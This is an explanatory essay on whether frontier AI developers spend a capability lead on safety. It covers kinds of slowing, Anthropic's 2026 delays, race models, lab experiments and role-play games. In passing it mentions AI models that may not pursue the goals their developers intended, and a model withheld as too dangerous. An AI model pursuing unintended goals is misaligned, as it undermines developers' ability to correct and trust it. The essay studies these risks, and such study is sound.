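# Spending a capability lead on safety: theory, plans and what leaders have done

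## What it means to hold a lead and to spend it

In AI strategy, a capability lead is how far the developer with the most capable system (the leader) is ahead of its closest competitor (the follower). It is measured as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The main contenders for first place in recent years have been OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. They compete with frontier models, AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

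Some strategists who think advanced AI could be catastrophic want a careful developer to lead. Their plan, the lead-then-slow strategy, is for that developer to get ahead, then slow down for safety while still ahead. A developer that does this spends, or burns, its lead by deliberately giving up some of its time advantage to do safety work before going further. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even though a rival will then overtake. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in that work.

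### Why get ahead in order to slow down

The argument for spending a lead on safety starts with the time that safety work takes. Developers have to check whether a model pursues the goals they intended, fix it if it does not, and repeat this for each stronger model. AI can do much of that research, but Carlsmith points out that it still matters how long the AI has to do it. Making a system safe can also carry a "safety tax" of extra time, money or lost performance. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the example of companies choosing safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. A developer with a rival a few weeks behind would probably lose its lead by doing that.

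*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Race models formalise this worry. How much it troubles a firm depends partly on what these models call enmity, which is how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win safely than to win itself. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligent AI first and at 60 percent if its competitor does. If the country has no enmity, that ten-point difference is its only reason to hurry. High enmity adds a second reason, because the country also dreads the futures in which everyone survives and the competitor is in charge. A lead makes it possible to slow down despite this pressure, because the leader doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

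One argument against slowing down at once is that safety work done early may be wasted. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sets out the argument that such work probably goes better just before the risky system exists, so the best course might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

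The time a lead provides would matter most during an intelligence explosion, which is also when the lead may be shortest. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A leader that saves its lead for this period has months to spend when each month matters a great deal.

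The strategy has serious critics, and even its supporters admit some of its problems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He wants Anthropic to have a leading position because it gives the company more power to pull rivals towards better practices, and he does not describe its purpose as rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Carlsmith adds that a lead provides only as much time as its own length, which might not be much if everyone is racing to get one. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* rejects the whole idea, arguing that today's engineers lack the scientific understanding to make such systems do what they intend. If that is right, a lead of a few months would not help whoever held it.

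Even on the view most favorable to this plan, getting ahead improves safety only if the developer later slows down. A developer that never slows down has sped up the race without improving safety. It therefore matters a good deal whether leaders do slow down, and the answer depends on what counts as slowing.

### Four kinds of slowing

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) refers to delaying "AI deployment and/or development", but the two kinds of delay are very different. A company can withhold a model from its customers for months without delaying its research at all. People use "slowing down" to mean at least four different measures.

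| Measure | What the developer does | Capability research | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Keeps a finished model from customers while development goes on | Continues | Slow |
| Training pause | Stops or postpones the training of a more capable model | Slows | Continue with existing models |
| Waiting period | For a fixed time after training, does not use a new model to build more capable ones | Slows, to the extent that AI does the research | Continue |
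| Moving resources | Shifts staff or computing power to safety | Slows only if the resources come from it | Slow if the computing power comes from serving customers |

Anthropic took all four steps in the autumn of 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times, the company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, when it learns from a very large dataset. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period and moved staff to security and monitoring.

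Of these, a release hold does the least to slow capability, because the company keeps building its next model. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in the spring of 2026, its own staff had access to it, as Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reported. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, made the same distinction in September. He remarked that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A hold can still protect people from misuse. It can also cost a lot of revenue, which may slow research later if that money would have paid for computing power.

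A training pause is more restrictive, but it doesn't stop all progress. The AI Futures Project considers an extreme version, in which a company must use all its computing power to serve customers, and still finds two gaps. The company might generate training data and save it for later, and its engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Postponing a single pretraining run is less restrictive, since the company can keep working on existing models.

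A waiting period slows research more when AI is doing more of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so delaying the use of a new model could slow progress. But during the 14 days researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests a related rule under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. It expects the rule to have the most effect where AI is speeding up research most.

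Whether giving safety more staff and computing power slows a company down depends on where they come from. In Gan's (2026) *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of how a regulator might slow a frontier company, the company starts with half its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. One of the rules Gan studies takes the extra safety share entirely from customers and leaves capability research unchanged. The AI Futures Project would instead require at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Only the second policy would slow the company down, though a company could announce either one as a commitment of computing power to safety.

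### How many months a lead buys

The following arithmetic is the author's own. Suppose a dangerous stretch of development takes D months at full speed, and the leader enters it L months before a follower. If the follower goes at full speed, it finishes D + L months after the leader entered. The leader can therefore also take D + L months and finish level with the follower. If D = 6 and L = 3, the leader can take 9 months, which is two-thirds of full speed. This uses up the whole lead, so a leader that wants to finish first has to go faster.

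Gan does the same calculation on a larger scale, for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's illustrative estimate for this period is 18 months at full speed. Gan allows 12 months of delay, which extends the period to 30 months and reduces the average pace to 60 percent of full speed.

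Those 12 months are the time the closest rival would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan also cites an estimate that the leader is only four to eight months ahead. A likely reason the two figures differ is that followers copy the leader. They train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), and they may steal its methods or the model itself. When the leader stops producing anything new to copy, the follower has to do more of the work alone. Under the definition used here, the lead is the longer figure, but that figure is also more speculative because no one has seen a leader stop.

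Copying also shortens a lead while it lasts. If imitation or theft removes a share x of the lead, only L(1 − x) is left to spend. With x = 0.5, the three months in the first example shrink to one and a half, so the leader has 7.5 months for the stretch instead of 9 and must work at 80 percent of full speed. Security work that prevented this loss would restore the month and a half, so a company has both a commercial and a safety reason to do it.

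The sum leaves out luck. *Pause from behind losing heroically* notes that a follower close behind may make a lucky discovery and catch up early. A prudent leader would therefore not plan to use the last week of its lead. The sum also treats every month of delay as equally useful. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowing to come late, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. It objects to a constant cut in research computing power because that would add most of the time early. A leader also cannot stop for as long as it likes and make up the time afterwards. If it has a three-month lead and halts for four months, the follower moves ahead, at least for a while.

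### Five tests

Companies delay models for many reasons, and they look best when they say the reason is safety. Five questions help to tell whether a company that delayed a model was spending a lead on safety.

1. Was the developer ahead on the evidence of the time? If it was behind, it had no lead to spend, and slowing down was closer to dropping out of the race. Later rankings do not settle this, since a company can only give up an advantage that it has some reason to believe in.

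2. Did it slow something it could have continued? A model may be late because it does not work yet, or because the company is short of chips. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with several costly choices, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks other legitimate considerations forced its hand in some of them, in ways not always obvious to the public. The six-week training delay shows how hard this is to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

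3. Did it give safety as the reason then, and not only afterwards? Mythos passes easily on this point, since Amodei had presented the model as too dangerous to launch while the company was holding it back. His statement that the hold had probably cost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months came only in October, after the release. The reason dates from the time, but the estimate of the sacrifice does not.

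4. Did the time go into safety work? Anthropic says that its training delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a concrete result, though a count of issues gives no idea of how serious they were, and security is only part of safety. Research is harder still to classify. The AI Futures Project expects most of it to be a mixture of safety and capability work, and would therefore make companies publish what they do with their safety computing power, so that any capability gains go to competitors too.

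5. What did the delay cost, and did rivals use it? When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed the call as "cost-free" rhetoric, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported. Amodei maintains that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this is sometimes true. The cost to look for is lost time relative to the follower, with lost sales counted separately. If the follower gained nothing, because it slowed too or was stuck, the leader may have behaved well and still have its whole lead.

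A case counts in full when the first four answers are yes and the fifth shows that the developer gave up some of its lead. Most real delays will fall short on at least one question, and knowing which ones is more useful than a single verdict.

The evidence on whether leaders spend a lead on safety varies in how much trust it deserves. Race models show what follows from assumed motives, and experiments show what people do when the stakes are small. Written promises show what a company was willing to say, but as TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out in 2025, the company can change them at will and judges its own compliance. Leaders' conduct is the best evidence, but there are few cases, and much of the record comes from the companies themselves. The older cases from biology have fuller archives but resemble a commercial race less closely.

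## What mathematical models of races predict a leader will do

A race model describes a contest with a few rules, which researchers use to work out what each team would do in its own interest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built one of the simplest for AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later researchers have started from it. The leader in their model spends its lead on safety, often all of it, but a small lead allows for little safety.

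### A leader and one known follower

Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a rival whose AI is safe gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster).

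Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but it has to think about how the follower would respond. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, so the gamble is worth about s − Δ. If the follower instead lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI is safe, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The follower gambles if

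s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets s = min(1, Δ/e), the most safety it can choose without giving the follower a reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) also derives it, as a special case of a broader model, and adds the follower's choice, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when the gap is smaller than e. Those two choices make the scores equal, so the leader has used up its whole lead.

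When enmity (e) is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level (s) of 0.2, and the leader wins with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. A gap of 0.5 allows complete safety. If enmity rises to 1, the same gap allows only half as much safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Both teams would prefer a safe race. In the example with the small gap, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 and the follower 0.1. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would be five times higher, at 1 and 0.5. But the follower would then be tempted to cut corners and win, and the leader is in danger because it cannot trust the follower to stay behind.

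### More rivals and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. When µ = 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

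The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that do not know even that. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
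| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Such a team has a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 similar rivals. Cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, this gives s = 1, so neither has a reason to cut safety.

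A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the follower is close, however strong they both are. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both high, but it can be safer when both are low. When teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can reduce the danger if µ is high enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

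Emery and colleagues think the case against openness rests on an extreme assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, a higher score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is, which they measure with a parameter m. A team that is 0.1 ahead on score has a 65 percent chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88 percent chance at m = 20. It wins every time only if m is infinite.

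Teams have less reason to cut corners when luck may decide the race. If they can see that they are far apart, they then become much more careful, whereas teams that know only their own capability continue to take risks. In the case Emery and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. A leader with a large lead would therefore do well to let rivals see it, at least where progress is hard to predict. Revealing a small lead could make the teams race harder.

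They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers' systems are dangerous too, part of the benefit of a team's caution depends on what other teams do, and each team relies on the others to be careful. If the winner's precautions account for half of overall safety, e is 0.9, and nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if everything depended on the winner, unless it was already completely safe. A cautious leader benefits less from its lead, since the follower can still cause the disaster after losing.

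*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also focuses on the number of rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

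Giving such firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra money or computing power can make the race safer because some of it goes into safety. That fits the idea that a leader with ample resources can be careful. The result is much less encouraging when four or five companies have similar capabilities.

### When a bigger gap is more dangerous

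In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a bigger gap never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different answer by modelling a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a technology in random steps, from level 1 to level 3, and in each period they can use it or wait. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and reliable. A leader at level 2 can therefore use its lead to wait for level 3, though the follower may catch up first or risk using a version it barely understands.

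Whether the follower takes a large risk depends on enmity and on how well its cruder technology works. If enmity makes it desperate and it has a fair chance of success, it takes the risk while it is behind. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more careful, so the race is safer after the lead has gone. If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, it waits, and the race is safer while the lead lasts. A leader facing a desperate follower sometimes also chooses a riskier version, because winning quickly stops the follower from causing a disaster. The leader no longer has this motive if a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

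Suppose two states are tied at level 2, and a state's payoff falls by e, the enmity between them, if its rival wins and by 1 if there is a disaster. If both wait for the safe technology, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected loss of e/2. If one state instead tries the weaker version once, the attempt ends the race with probability q and causes a disaster with probability δ. Trying it reduces that state's expected loss from a rival's win by qe/2 but adds an expected loss of δ from disaster. Both states therefore wait only if qe ≤ 2δ. This is Stafford and colleagues' condition, provided that the more powerful version is too risky to be tempting. In one of their examples, q is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, so waiting requires an enmity of no more than 0.2.

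In their model, using a lead for safety research could make the race more dangerous if the research brings only a small improvement. When e = 0.3, in the safest equilibrium they find, the leader waits if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Below about 17 percent, neither state waits, and both use the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore cause a cautious leader to go ahead, and the total danger might rise. Larger improvements reduce the total danger. A bigger lead can also make the race more dangerous in this model, but lower enmity never does.

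A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. They compare it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Money would not work as well, because a follower could take one large payment and keep racing, while a leader making regular payments would stop once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

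Whether such a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. If early AI advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a distant follower to stay out. If those advances are valuable and finishing first brings large gains, the follower has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A leader that builds the biggest possible lead for safety might therefore leave itself no reason to make a deal.

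In the 1980s, economists studied how firms behave when they race for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) finds that under some conditions even a tiny head start can drive rivals out. If a firm that is behind can't leapfrog the leader, it has little reason to pay for research that will probably lose, and the race turns into a monopoly. The leader may then slow to the pace a monopolist would choose.

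A leader that still has an active rival is not free to slow down as a secure monopolist is. In *Racing with Uncertainty* by Harris and Vickers (1987), where chance affects how fast firms progress, the leader works harder than the follower. Followers in such models can become discouraged, while the leader is closer to the prize and has more reason to continue. Anyone expecting an AI leader to slow down would have to show that its position is closer to the secure monopolist's. That is doubtful, because followers can rejoin the race at little expense by copying the leader.

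These patent models also leave out the possibility of a disaster that harms every competitor. A leader in them slows down to save money and need not use any of the time it gains for safety, so it would fail the tests in the previous section unless it had another motive. Even so, a leader that did want to be careful would give up less by slowing down if its lead were secure.

### Pausing while the follower catches up

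*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, differs from the models so far in having a leader that stops and watches its rival catch up. Two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.

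The important difference is between slowing together and slowing alone. If both firms drop from full speed to the safe speed g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because part of what it loses by slowing down it regains from its rival's slower progress. If one firm slows alone, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two amounts divide the possible races into three kinds, according to how high the risk from racing is:

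| Risk from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race. Permanent joint slowing from level positions cannot last |
| Between the two amounts | Both racing and slowing are possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Slowing is possible, and racing from every position no longer is, because a leader could gain by slowing for a time even if its rival never did |

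In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the dividing lines at 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, so the race falls between them. The leader is 0.1 ahead and exactly level with safety knowledge. If it races at once and the follower also races, its expected profits are 0.345 in the model's units. If it slows down until the follower catches up, and the follower then keeps racing, they are 0.340. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the follower also slows down after catching up.

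The leader in this example is willing to give up its whole lead if it believes that the follower will stop when they are level. It accepts a tie because it values joint restraint more than being ahead in a dangerous race, whereas the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model was trying to finish first safely. Oddly, waiting is more attractive to the leader if the follower goes at full speed during the pause, because the follower then catches up sooner.

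Some of the model's results fit the lead-then-slow strategy, but one shows how it could fail. A leader whose systems are already more capable than safety knowledge can handle sometimes does best by racing a little further and then pausing. But if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader never pauses, even though racing is dangerous. Pausing would mean giving up a long period of growth, and its existing systems would remain dangerous until safety knowledge caught up. A leader that planned to slow down late might therefore no longer want to when the time came.

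Threats can make restraint last. Each firm can slow down for as long as the other does, and race forever if the other speeds up. If the threat to race is credible, this works exactly when both firms prefer slowing together to racing together. It works less well if firms can hide what they are building. If rivals see a new system only three months after its maker builds it, and g is 0.5, a firm that cheats could gain the equivalent of a month and a half of full-speed work before anyone notices. At moderate risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

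*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also tests whether teams can keep one another careful. The teams in its model tend to copy whatever has worked well for others rather than calculate a best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads. Some teams are always safe, some are always reckless, and some begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Reckless teams work faster by a factor v, but have a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

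When a large prize is close, two safe teams racing for it share it, and so do two reckless teams. The reckless teams reach it v times as fast but lose it with probability p, so safety is better for the population as a whole if p > 1 − 1/v. Safety spreads only if p is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3v). This is because a safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against a reckless one, while a reckless team gets half against another reckless team and all of it against a safe one, which is three times as much in total before adjusting for speed and risk.

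With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are disaster risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but reckless teams come to dominate. Han and colleagues find that reckless teams make up 81 percent of the population in the long run at a disaster risk of 75 percent, and disappear at 90 percent. Teams that respond in kind cannot prevent the problem when the prize is close, because one careless round from a rival puts them behind. They do much better when the prize is far away and the race consists of many small rounds. This is discouraging for the lead-then-slow strategy, in which the leader saves most of its restraint for the end, although Han and colleagues compare short races with long ones and do not follow a single race from start to finish.

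A binding promise might help where imitation does not. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer development gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because a leader that could speed up again at will would not have the same effect on its rivals.

Firms may also delay release for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early to be first, but can also make them hold back so that a rival goes first and bears the cost of discovering the dangers. From outside, such a delay could look very much like a safety decision.

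### What a real leader faces

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, which an actual company doesn't. Suppose e = 0.5 and the true gap is 0.2, so the leader could choose s = 0.4, and suppose the follower knows the true gap and can respond to the leader's choice. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.15 chooses s = 0.3 and wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader that thinks it is 0.25 chooses s = 0.5, and the follower overtakes it by cutting its own safety to about 0.3. The risk of disaster is again 70 percent, but the leader has also lost the race. The leader's expected payoff is 0.3 after the underestimate and 0.15 after the overestimate. A leader that is unsure of the gap therefore has good reason to assume that it is small and to take fewer precautions than its lead would allow.

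It also makes just one decision in that model. A real company can slow down for a few weeks, see whether its rivals respond and then reconsider. Being able to change course makes a pause easier to try, but it also makes a promise of restraint less believable. That matters because several of the models above suggest that a leader's restraint depends on what it expects its rival to do next.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out any money earned before the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh include profits along the way. In their model, if the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, doubling the profit growth from a firm's own progress doubles the level of risk at which it would slow down alone. But their firms pay nothing for development, while a real leader needs revenue or investors to buy the computing power that keeps it ahead.

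Finally, the follower's capability in the 2013 model stays fixed while the leader takes precautions. Fudenberg and Koh let the follower catch up, but only at the same top speed as the leader, and each state in Stafford and colleagues' model learns at a rate that does not depend on the other's progress. Because real followers copy the leader, a leader may lose less by pausing than these models imply, though a follower that already has what it needs to make the next advance would not slow down.

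## How people behave when ahead in race experiments and simulation games

Economists test race models by paying volunteers to compete in simplified research races. AI strategists have asked policymakers, researchers and people from industry to play the contenders in role-play games. The laboratory results on how leaders behave are mixed, and none of the experiments below gave leaders a safety reason to slow down. In the role-play games, players nearly always kept developing more powerful AI, even after it had caused trouble.

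### Laboratory races

In Harris and Vickers's patent-race model, the leader works harder than the follower. Zizzo's experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), found little support for this. Subjects in the lead invested no more than followers who were not far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicts, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap grew. Tied subjects did invest more near the finish, as predicted, but investment rose with progress generally, so the tie may not have been the cause. A leader who matches the follower's effort will usually stay in front, so these results are not evidence that people give up a lead.

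Zizzo's race had a finish line, which AI development may not have. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races that could go on indefinitely and offered several prizes. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether the rivals keep competing or one takes a permanent lead, after which total research falls. The subjects were much less sensitive to those changes. In most versions of the experiment, one player became an entrenched leader whether or not the theory predicted it. Breitmoser and colleagues propose a revised theory in which players sometimes make mistakes.

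Subjects invested most when their rivals were close. This gives some support to the idea that a big lead lets everyone relax, although investment may have fallen at wider gaps partly because followers gave up. The result is less encouraging for a leader who is only a few months ahead.

A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired subjects anonymously and gave some of them a head start. Players worked hardest when tied, and leaders worked harder than followers, which is closer to Harris and Vickers's prediction than Zizzo's result was. Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between rivals. If AI companies respond the same way, a follower might work harder after copying the leader.

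### What a tie is worth

How much a leader loses by letting its rival catch up depends on what happens once they are level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues varied what happens at that point in two experiments in Zurich, mostly with students (*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, 2014).

Subjects played in pairs. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up one step in technology. An n percent chance cost 600(n/100)² points, so a 20 percent chance cost 24 points and a 40 percent chance cost 96. A player who was behind got an extra 30 percentage points of chance free, to represent copying. At the end of the round, a player who was ahead received 200 points and a player who was behind received nothing. Players who were level either split the 200 points or got nothing, depending on the version. The version in which they got nothing resembles a price war between two companies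 selling the same product.

One of the experiments had 86 subjects, who played games with no fixed end. After each round, a short game had an 80 percent chance of stopping and a long game had a 10 percent chance. The table gives the average chance of advancing that subjects bought in the first round, excluding the free 30 points. The figures are approximate, calculated from the differences that Aghion and colleagues report.

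| Position and type of game | Tie pays half the prize | Tie pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Level, long game | 28% | 38% |
| Level, short game | 21% | 27% |
| Behind, long game | 30% | 24% |
| Behind, short game | 26% | 15% |

When a tie paid nothing, players who were level tried harder to get ahead, and followers tried less hard to catch up. Both results agree with the theory Aghion and colleagues were testing. The theory also correctly predicted that followers would be less discouraged in long games, where they have time to take the lead after drawing level.

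A leader who spends its lead by letting the follower catch up loses 100 points a round if tied players share the prize and 200 if they get nothing, so fierce competition doubles the loss from waiting. It also slows the follower slightly. In the long games, the follower's chance of catching up in the opening round fell from about 60 to about 54 percent, including the free 30 points.

Subjects seem to have wanted the lead for more than the money. Being ahead for one round was worth one Swiss franc. The author calculated that a level player in a short game who cared only about expected earnings would buy roughly a 10 percent chance when a tie paid half the prize and a 20 percent chance when it paid nothing. Subjects bought 21 and 27 percent on average. Some may have misjudged the odds, and others may have liked winning.

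The other experiment had 118 subjects and lasted 50 rounds. The player in front finished an average of 11.7 steps up when tied players shared the prize and 13.5 when they got nothing. Pairs also spent less of the game tied when ties earned nothing. Making ties worthless sped up the race and produced more leads, though players stood to lose more by giving up a lead.

Aghion and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how leaders behave. In their theory a leader does no research, because the follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so the gap can never exceed one step. The experiment with no fixed end imposed this by letting only the follower invest when one player was ahead. Leaders in the 50-round games could pull further ahead, but the main results concern level players, followers and the total progress of each pair. The leader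 in Harris and Vickers's model works hard because that model makes a different assumption about what a leader can gain by going on.

In all of these experiments, subjects chose only how much to invest in getting ahead, so even a clear slowdown would not count as using a lead to improve safety. Nobody could cause a disaster either. Subjects in Zurich received about 45 to 50 dollars for an hour and a half, and the worst possible outcome was a smaller payment.

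Laboratory experiments are good at separating the effect of being ahead from the character of the people who get there, because they can assign positions at random. Companies that lead in AI got there partly because they wanted to, and a developer ambitious enough to take the lead may be unusually reluctant to give it up. Random assignment doesn't select for that ambition, so experiments probably understate how hard a real leader would find it to stop.

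### Intelligence Rising

Role-play games include the catastrophe that laboratory experiments leave out, at least as part of the story. The best-documented one is Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes its early versions. By then the designers had held over 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants.

The earliest games had few rules. Players acted as a government, company or other organisation and could attempt almost anything, including espionage, breaking up technology companies and poaching a rival's researchers. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated and chose secret and public actions, then a facilitator told them how the world had changed. One game in Cambridge, with players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with reports that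 someone had built AGI. Sources within the game were anywhere from 25 to 75 percent confident that it was safe.

A later version had eight players, who ran the American and Chinese governments, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tencent. Each organisation received a limited amount of AI talent every turn and divided it between research and products. Players rolled one die for each unit of talent to see whether a project succeeded, and success unlocked more advanced technologies. A measure called "world chaos" tracked how much AI was damaging global stability.

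Avin and colleagues report that in almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had already proved risky. They do not count how often the player in front slowed down, but this pattern leaves few games in which a leader could have held back alone. The pattern comes from the eight-player version, which the designers had played only a small number of times, so "almost all games" does not mean almost all of 30.

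The rules may also have encouraged players to keep researching, since allocating talent to unlock the next technology was an obvious move and more interesting than stopping. Avin and colleagues noticed that some players, overwhelmed by the options, chose research at random or took the first target that seemed good enough. They attribute this partly to the game's design, but think real developers could face the same problem if AI speeds up research.

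Players in these games did show restraint, mainly through agreements. They often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to reach a good outcome. Agreement was easier if they began early in the game and kept extending it, or if they recognised a shared threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion or a major accident. The benefit of starting early counts against a strategy of taking the lead first and slowing down later. The effect of a shared threat fits that strategy better, since the danger should be easier to see late in a race, but players who wait for a major accident may act too late.

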